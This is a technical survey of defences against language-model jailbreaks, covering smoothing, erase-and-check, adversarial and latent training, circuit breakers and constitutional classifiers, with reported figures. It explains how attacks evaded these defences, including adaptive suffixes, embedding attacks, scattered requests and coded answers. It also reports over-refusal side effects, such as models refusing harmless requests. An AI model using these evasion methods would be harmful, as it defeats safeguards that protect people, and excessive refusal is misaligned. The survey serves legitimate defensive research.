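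The new condition fits the data better, but $\varepsilon$ comes from measuring known attacks, so the resulting number depends on future attacks being about as fragile as past ones. An attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to look for less fragile attacks, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack by optimising suffixes against a simplified version of SmoothLLM that allowed gradients, but these suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, using an attack that searched for 20-token suffixes with full knowledge of each defence. On three models, it beat a perplexity filter every time. SmoothLLM blocked 62% to 68% of the attacks, so about a third succeeded, compared with less than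 1% of the earlier suffix attacks against it.

Chen and colleagues suspect that even this overstates SmoothLLM's robustness. The random alterations may only have stalled the attack's search, as randomness did with image defences.

### Voting over rewrites

If random typos harm ordinary answers and do little to stop fluent jailbreaks, rewording the copies might work better. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the typos with seven kinds of rewrite, including summaries, translations and corrected spelling. A small network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt. It learned to use summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, because these can strip away a fictional cover story, and lighter edits more often for harmless prompts.

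The tests used 50 harmful requests on Vicuna, with attacks prepared against the undefended model. The defence cut the rewording attack's success rate from 100% to 20%, compared with 46% for SmoothLLM with scattered replacements. The AlpacaEval score for ordinary answers fell from 86.9% to 84.4% with the defence and to 58.7% with SmoothLLM. When run directly against the defended model, the rewording attack succeeded 34% of the time, and an attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 42% of the time. The chooser had trained on examples of the rewording attack, though not on the same prompts, so the results for that attack are probably a little generous.

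Ji and colleagues offered no certificate, which would need an agreed measure of how far an attacker has changed a prompt's meaning.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, described in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), makes no assumption about how fragile a suffix is. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ erased tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence flags the prompt.

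The guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. Let $P$ be a harmful request and $s$ a suffix of $\ell$ tokens, where $\ell$ is at most $d$:

1. The attacker submits $P$ followed by $s$.
2. The defence checks the versions with 1, 2, and so on up to $d$ tokens missing from the end.
3. Since $\ell \le d$, one of these versions is missing exactly $\ell$ tokens. That version is $P$ itself.
4. If the filter flags $P$, the defence flags the attacked prompt, whatever $s$ contains.

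So over any set of harmful requests, the defence detects the attacked versions at least as often as the filter detects the bare requests. This holds whether the suffix is gibberish or fluent text, and even if the attacker knows everything about the filter. The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on the bare requests, so Kumar and colleagues can calculate it without running any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. These are therefore the certified accuracies. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the training and test requests came from the same collection. But the erasing clearly matters. When they optimised 20-token suffixes against the DistilBERT filter used without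 erasing, every harmful prompt got past it.

The proof covers only harmful prompts. Each shortened version of a harmless prompt is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of error on each of 21 versions, it would wrongly flag 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured only 2% to 3%, partly because the versions resemble each other and partly because they had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. Their 520 harmless prompts came from ChatGPT, so real traffic could be harder to classify. In tests by Ji and colleagues, erase-and-check lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 86.9% to 62.8%, which they attributed to false alarms.

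The amount of computation also depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If the attacker can add only a suffix of up to $d$ tokens, the defence runs the filter $d+1$ times. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the defence has to try every possible set of up to $d$ deletions. With the fast DistilBERT filter, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

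Deleting parts of a prompt cannot recover the bare request from a jailbreak that rewords it or builds a story around it. Ji and colleagues found that the evolved hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against erase-and-check on Vicuna 60% of the time when the attack program could work directly against the defence.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested whether the assumptions behind such defences hold for fluent jailbreaks. They ran six defences on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and collected 13,800 records. Most of the tests used 100 single prompts from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, none of them tuned to any defence. A trained safety classifier judged the answers, and three people checked some of its labels.

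| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

None of the defences changed the average much. Of the two other methods in the single-prompt tests, voting over rewrites was slightly worse than no defence, and voting over copies in which the model fills in hidden words averaged 10.66%. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this from the defences' assumptions. A few typos don't change what a role-play story means, so $\alpha$ should be close to zero and SmoothLLM's vote should mostly match what the undefended model would have done.

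They also conclude that defences can make models less safe, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Their main example is Phi-4, where jailbreaks succeeded 38% of the time with SmoothLLM and 24% without it. They suggest that the typos disturb the wording that triggers a refusal. The difference has a p-value of about 0.03, but they tested 30 combinations of model and defence, and one or two would reach that level by chance even if no defence had any effect.

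The perplexity filter's results give a better idea of the noise. The filter never flagged a prompt, so it can't have caused the drop in the success rate on Phi-4, from 24% with no defence to 11% in those runs. That 13-point drop is almost as large as the 14-point rise blamed on SmoothLLM. Chance may not be the only reason for the drop, because Pratap and colleagues mention a separate token-ratio rule that filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, but they don't explain what that involved.

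The figures for erase-and-check have a similar problem. As Kumar and colleagues define it, the defence can block a prompt but can't make a model more willing to answer one, so it can't explain why DeepSeek-R1's rate of successful jailbreaks rose from zero to 11%. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful jailbreaks among 283 records in which every shortened version was unsafe. The original rule blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so their implementation may have worked differently.

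Only Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 contribute to the undefended average, since the other four models refused all 100 jailbreaks. The audit is therefore better evidence about those two models than about defences in general. It also shows that, at least for these prompts, choosing a different model could matter far more than adding one of these defences.

Even the models that refused everything were vulnerable to harmful requests spread over four turns of conversation. Against these requests, Pratap and colleagues used their sixth defence, a monitor that reads the conversation after each turn. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, and the success rate ranged from 5% on OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1. The monitor missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks. The study had no comparison without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks.

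### What a certificate guarantees

Certificates that assume nothing about how fragile an attack is do exist for text, but they cover only small changes. One of the methods Chen and colleagues analyse shows why. Take a detector that gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. Hide each token independently with probability $\beta$, and let $g(x)$ be the average score over many random hidings of the prompt $x$. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, the chance that all $d$ are hidden is $\beta^d$. Whenever that happens, nothing distinguishes the attacked prompt from the original. The attacker can therefore affect only the remaining cases, and

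$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge g(x) - (1-\beta^d)$$

If the detector is always right about the original and flags prompts that score at least 0.5, hiding 90% of tokens gives a guarantee that covers up to six changed tokens. To cover a 20-token suffix, the defender would have to hide about 97% of the prompt, and hardly any detector could recognise a harmful request from what remained.

Chen and colleagues did somewhat better by replacing tokens at random instead of hiding them, but the guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o covered only about two changed tokens on average, and the guarantee for one based on Llama 3 covered 6.4 when the attacker could change only a suffix region. Researchers are still working on stronger results, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis meant to apply to any defence that votes over altered prompts.

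A certificate is most useful when its conditions match what an attacker has to do. Erase-and-check comes closest, because suffix attacks add a limited number of tokens to the end of a request, and the proof holds however the suffix is chosen. But attackers don't have to use a suffix. The certificate doesn't cover other attacks, so only testing can show whether the defence works against them.

Even when its conditions hold, erase-and-check guarantees only the detection rate that its filter achieves on the starting prompt $P$. The proof works for any $P$, including a fluent jailbreak, so if someone adds a suffix to a role-play jailbreak, the defence will catch it at least as often as the filter catches the role-play jailbreak alone. The certified 92% and 100% are for blunt AdvBench requests, and the filter could detect fluent jailbreaks much less often.

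## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training gave image classifiers their best protection, but the version Jain and colleagues tried on language models in 2023 gave almost none. Searching for new attacks during training took too much compute, so they trained on harmful prompts that people had written. From 2024, other researchers greatly reduced the compute needed for the search by attacking the model's internal representations instead of its input text. Models trained this way resist several kinds of jailbreak much better, but some also refuse more harmless requests. Independent researchers soon refuted one of the strongest claims about a related method.

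### Why the image recipe did not carry over

For images, about ten gradient steps are enough to find a strong attack. Jain and colleagues note that finding a single adversarial suffix for a language model could take hours, even on several GPUs. A modest training run of 1,000 steps with 64 examples each would need 64,000 attacks, and at one hour per attack, finding them would take more than seven years.

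It is also unclear which training examples to attack. Every training image has a correct label, so an attacker can always try to change the classifier's answer. A jailbreak prevents a refusal, and a model shouldn't refuse harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, so only the harmful requests in the training data have an attacked version. Jain and colleagues found that training on harmful requests alone doesn't work, because the model soon refuses everything.

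A third problem is that the defender has to specify which changes the attacker may make. The norm bound does this for images, but in the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can list in advance all the ways to disguise a request. Developers train on the attacks they know, and attackers then find others.

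### The 2023 baseline

Jain and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model and the instructions used to train Alpaca, which are mostly harmless. At a mixing rate of 0.2, they replaced about a fifth of the instructions with harmful prompts and trained the model to answer these with a stock refusal. The harmful prompts came from a large collection that people had written while red teaming Anthropic's models. In one run, they mixed in the harmful prompts from the start of instruction training, and in another, they started with the finished Alpaca model and trained it on the mixture for 500 steps.

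| Training | AlpacaEval score | Success rate, request alone | Success rate, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 48.51% | 95% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 44.97% | 94% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts mixed into 500 further steps | 47.39% | 89% | 95% |

At best, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell by six points. With a suffix, it hardly moved.

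This experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training. The training prompts contained no optimised suffixes, and nobody updated them as the model changed. Even the better of the two models still answered 89% of harmful requests without a suffix, so a suffix had few refusals to overcome. The experiment mainly shows that training on a moderate amount of human-written prompts, though it takes less compute, is not an adequate substitute for training on attacks found during the process.

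The red-teaming collection also contained harmful answers, and Jain and colleagues tried training the model away from these answers as well as towards refusals. At a mixing rate of 0.2, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". At 0.1 and 0.05, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. The researchers considered the model practically unusable and did not report its robustness.

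The training objective may explain this. It lowers $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a harmful answer. Since $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, training keeps lowering $p$ long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary words, so training this strongly against them probably damaged the model's ability to write anything else.

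### R2D2 and attacks that change with the model

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a paper mainly about a benchmark for jailbreaks, introduced the first method to put the suffix search inside the training loop with good results. They called it Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. A full search took 20 minutes per attack on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so they kept a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improved them gradually:

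1. Pick eight attacks at random from the pool and improve each with five steps of suffix search against the current model.
2. Train the model to refuse these attacks, and also train it on ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 updates of the model, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The run had 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. A full search for eight new attacks at every update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

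The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}$$

Here $x$ is the attacked request, $t$ is the harmful reply that the suffix is meant to produce, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The last term is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply. Its gradient is $p/(1-p)$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the push fades as the harmful reply becomes unlikely, unlike the push that seems to have ruined the 2023 model.

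The suffix attack succeeded 5.9% of the time on the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% on two Llama 2 chat models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the suffix search, such as those in which a language model repeatedly rewords the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

They reported only a moderate loss of quality: the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5. But Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a more serious problem. R2D2 refused harmless requests phrased as short commands, including "Tell me a story", but would tell one if asked politely. It also answered harmful requests when they were politely worded. The model had partly learned to refuse the grammatical style of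 its training prompts.

Standard knowledge tests had not detected this problem because they leave out the chat template, the markers at the start and end of each conversation turn. The safety tests and MT-Bench both used the template, but a model that refuses mainly one style of request can still look useful on MT-Bench.

### Continuous attacks on embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings directly by adding a small change $\delta_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, to the embedding of every token in a harmful request. They use ten gradient steps to find changes that make a harmful answer as likely as possible. The changed embeddings usually match no real tokens, so nobody could type the attack into a chatbot, but it still works for training. The norm bound $\epsilon$ is borrowed from image research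 and is used here for convenience in training, not as an assumption about real attackers.

Their first method, CAT, uses the following objective:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{chat}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the first expectation, $y$ is a refusal and $\hat y$ is the harmful answer. The second covers ordinary conversations, where $y$ is the normal reply. The trainer attacks only the harmful requests, which solves the problem of what to attack. The term for $\hat y$ again has no minimum, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to keep training from pushing it too far. They also tried R2D2's version of this term, but it gave a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness.

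Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained with the original model, whose probabilities are written $p_0$:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

$h$ measures how far training has shifted the model's preference from the harmful answer towards the refusal. The loss is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant the trainer chooses, so raising $h$ beyond this target does not reduce the loss further.

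On one A100, a model update took 3.2 seconds with either method and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation over a whole training run. They assume 2,000 R2D2 updates, four times as many as Mazeika and colleagues describe, so the saving may be smaller.

The rewording attack succeeded 10% of the time on a model trained with CAT and 40% on a comparable R2D2 model. The same attack still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B when they were trained with CAT. When trained with CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted all the attacks from three different programs.

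These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. Several of the same researchers later pointed out, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), that automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence, and that people still do better. Low success rates for such attacks therefore probably overstate a model's robustness.

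Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training on a Gemma model without the attacks, and the model became no more robust. The benefit came from searching for attacks during training rather than from further training on refusals, which helps to explain why the 2023 baseline failed. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' robustness to embedding attacks and their robustness to suffix attacks, although the reported p-value implies that they compared only about four models.

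### Latent adversarial training

The attack can also target a later stage of the computation by changing the activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so attacking them might help training remove the harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

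They divide the model into a first part $f$, which turns text into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into a reply. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ likely, and training then makes the safe answer $y$ likely despite that change:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big),\qquad \min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

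In practice they changed the activations at four layers spread through the model, and combined this with embedding attacks. To limit side effects, they penalised the model for answering ordinary conversations differently from before. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training, no attacks | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
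| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker supplies the opening of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Language model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of bad behaviour plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The extra refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, which seems to conflict with the control experiment on Gemma. However, the two refusal procedures differed, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model both towards safe answers and away from harmful ones. Adding the internal attacks to training still at least halved most of the remaining success rates. This addition helped most clearly against rewording, where refusal training without attacks had not helped.

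The combined method took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a smaller gap in GPU-hours, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as the combined method.

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, so it avoided R2D2's main fault. However, Sheshadri and colleagues manually found jailbreaks that worked on it.

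### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, who had led the work on the 2023 suffix attack, later developed a defence that needs no attacks during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model must pass through similar internal states whenever it writes a harmful answer, however the attacker gets it to do so. If training disrupts those states, the defender doesn't need to anticipate the attack.

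They used two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because a request could trigger a refusal before the harmful states appear. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training compares the activations $r_\theta(x)$ of the model with those of a frozen copy of the original, $r_0(x)$:

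$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(r_0(x_s),\,r_\theta(x_s))\big)\;+\;c_r\,\big\|r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The first term rotates the activations on the harmful text $x_s$ away from the original ones until the two are at right angles. The cosine is then zero, and the maximum stops the term from pushing them further. The second term keeps the activations on the harmless text $x_r$ where they were. During training, the weight $c_s$ starts high and falls, while $c_r$ rises. If a model trained this way starts a harmful answer, the answer usually turns into incoherent text or a refusal.

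Zou and colleagues compared a Mistral model with circuit breakers to an ordinary one and to the R2D2 model, which is also based on Mistral:

| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Language model rewords the request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker supplies the opening of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
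| Average over all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against the suffix attack it had trained on and much worse against the other attacks shown. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. However, they protected best against kinds of harm similar to those in the circuit-breaker set, so the defender still has to anticipate what attackers will ask for, though not which attack methods they will use.

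Scores for conversation and knowledge fell by less than 1%. The side effect was clearer in refusals of real users' harmless requests, which rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, the increase on Llama-3-8B would mean 40,000 more wrongful refusals a day. These are 2024 figures for small models, and the effect on a current model could be quite different.

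### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues also claimed that circuit breakers withstand attacks on embeddings, which they used as a stand-in for the worst an attacker could do. They measured success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both rates to 100% with an improved embedding attack. They judged 20 answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. With one answer per request, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%.

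The result overturns the worst-case claim but is much weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreaks. An attacker can change a model's embeddings only with access to its parameters, and someone with that access can usually train the refusals away. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistic for closed commercial models and relevant mostly to open ones, though they suggest using embedding attacks to check surprisingly good results. They also reported that other testers were finding hand-written jailbreaks that worked against circuit breakers, but gave no success rates.

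Later work treats this re-evaluation as a standard that defences based on internal activations should meet. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) applied it to a detector that reads activations and whose reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings. Suffix attacks tuned to the detector succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, and their best attack on it, using full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 7% of the time. Other attackers may do better, since designers of defences have often underestimated what a determined attacker can do.

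### Recent work on continuous training

*MixAT* (2025) refines the embedding approach by adding some attacks on real tokens. It takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a further variant. The same paper describes a 2025 result, supported by theory and experiments, that training on suffixes of one length can protect a model against quadratically longer ones. Doubling the length used in training should therefore roughly quadruple the length the model can resist. This would help a trainer considerably, because searching for short suffixes takes less compute.

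It is less obvious why training on embeddings that match no real text should protect against attacks that use real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this question in a much simplified model with linear attention and a linear embedding step. The analysis also led to an extra penalty term that improves training. A result for such a simple model can suggest an explanation but can't guarantee how a full-sized chatbot will behave.

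### What model size adds

The evidence that larger models are naturally harder to attack is poor, so increasing model size may not remove the need for special training. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the families differed greatly from each other. Niloy and Rahaman also found in 2026 that size did not predict robustness among seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

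The most detailed study is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation in California. They turned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers, for example to recognise spam or judge whether a film review is positive. This let them clearly define a successful attack as one that changes a correct answer into a wrong one.

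Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, a suffix attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a 50-fold increase in size made the model easier to attack.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds, each time adding 200 attacks optimised against the current model. On several tasks, attack success rates fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round took more. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the study, found that a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

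Adversarial training protected models unevenly against new attacks. After training on adversarial strings at the end of a prompt, larger models also resisted strings inserted shortly before the end, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. This is worrying because moving the string changes an attack much less than switching from suffixes to role play.

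The study also compared the computation spent by each side. To hold the success rate at 2%, the relation between the attacker's computation $A$ and the defender's computation $D$ was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s<1$$

at every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to spend four times as much on training to make the attacker spend twice as much. Larger models shifted this relation in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if the trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from simple classifiers. They also used the slow suffix search for training, and a cheaper method based on embeddings or activations might improve the defender's position sooner.

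### What longer reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a planted message that tried to change the answer. The attack's success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

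Jailbreaks were an exception. When an attacking program reworded harmful requests, its success rate did not keep falling as the model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The program often found a wording that made it unclear whether answering would break the rules, and even human judges struggled to agree on such cases. Longer reasoning can't resolve this ambiguity, though it helps a model apply rules that are clear.

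Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models. As they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, with another model still refusing around 70% of them. These requests were undisguised, so the test measured ordinary refusals, not resistance to jailbreaks.

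Wu and colleagues checked models' reasoning for harmful content, regardless of the final answer, and found that robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. They argue that each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. This matters when users can read the reasoning, which many companies hide but open models show.

Extra reasoning may work best when added to adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a reasoning model that accepts images and text, and found that longer reasoning gave it little protection against attacks. After the part of the model that processes images was adversarially trained, longer reasoning made the model significantly more robust.

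## Trained classifiers guarding a deployed model

A perplexity filter can't distinguish a fluent jailbreak from normal text, so a better detector has to judge what a conversation is about. Developers of leading models now use trained classifiers for this, which are separate AI models that read prompts and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a system in January 2025 and one that needs much less computing power in January 2026. The newer system flagged about one request in 2,000, and testers working for rewards spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, and the strict classifiers on a 2026 model blocked many harmless questions.

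### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks in the single domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a jailbreak that works only now and then would be of little use to a non-expert trying to make such a weapon, who would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

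They begin with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In their example on chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medications and school chemistry. The permitted list is essential for keeping down false alarms. The training data then come from four sources:

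1. A model without refusal training writes questions on the topics in the constitution, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including long conversations.
4. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions and answers.

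When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers this way. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The training loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

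$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the right label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, which acts as a stabiliser. If $s_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$, the estimate is

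$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega\,\max_{\tau\le t} s_\tau$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the estimate gradually becomes the highest score so far. The maximum matches how the classifier is used, since the system stops an answer after one high score. Using the maximum from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the parameters.

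The output classifier doesn't see the question, so a user might get past it by first setting up a code with the model. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to do this.

### Two systems behind the 2025 results

The best-known results from 2025 come from two different systems. One was an early prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which human testers attacked. Anthropic recruited the testers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

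None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it.

The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The jailbreak attempts were a static test set, and the human testers never attacked this version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics,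 its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defences. About 14% of the prompts jailbroke a model with only its refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no refusal training counted as jailbroken only 16% of the time. They think this rate was low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

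In the most successful reports, testers exploited the grading in a similar way. Some turned a harmful question into an innocent one on a nearby topic, and others asked for very long answers that would cover many of the graded points. The apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

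### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that got past the older design. In one, attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, and the input classifier missed them. In the other, they had the model answer in innocent-looking substitute words, which the output classifier missed because it checked the answer without the question.

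Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce answer quality even less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts combining its parts, and a code is easier to spot next to the prompt that defines it. The standard input classifier worked well in this role, so no new classifier had to be trained. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the system needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of input and output classifiers.

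### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier to screen every exchange and pass the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage doesn't block the user, so the small classifier can be oversensitive.

The smaller classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost

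$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

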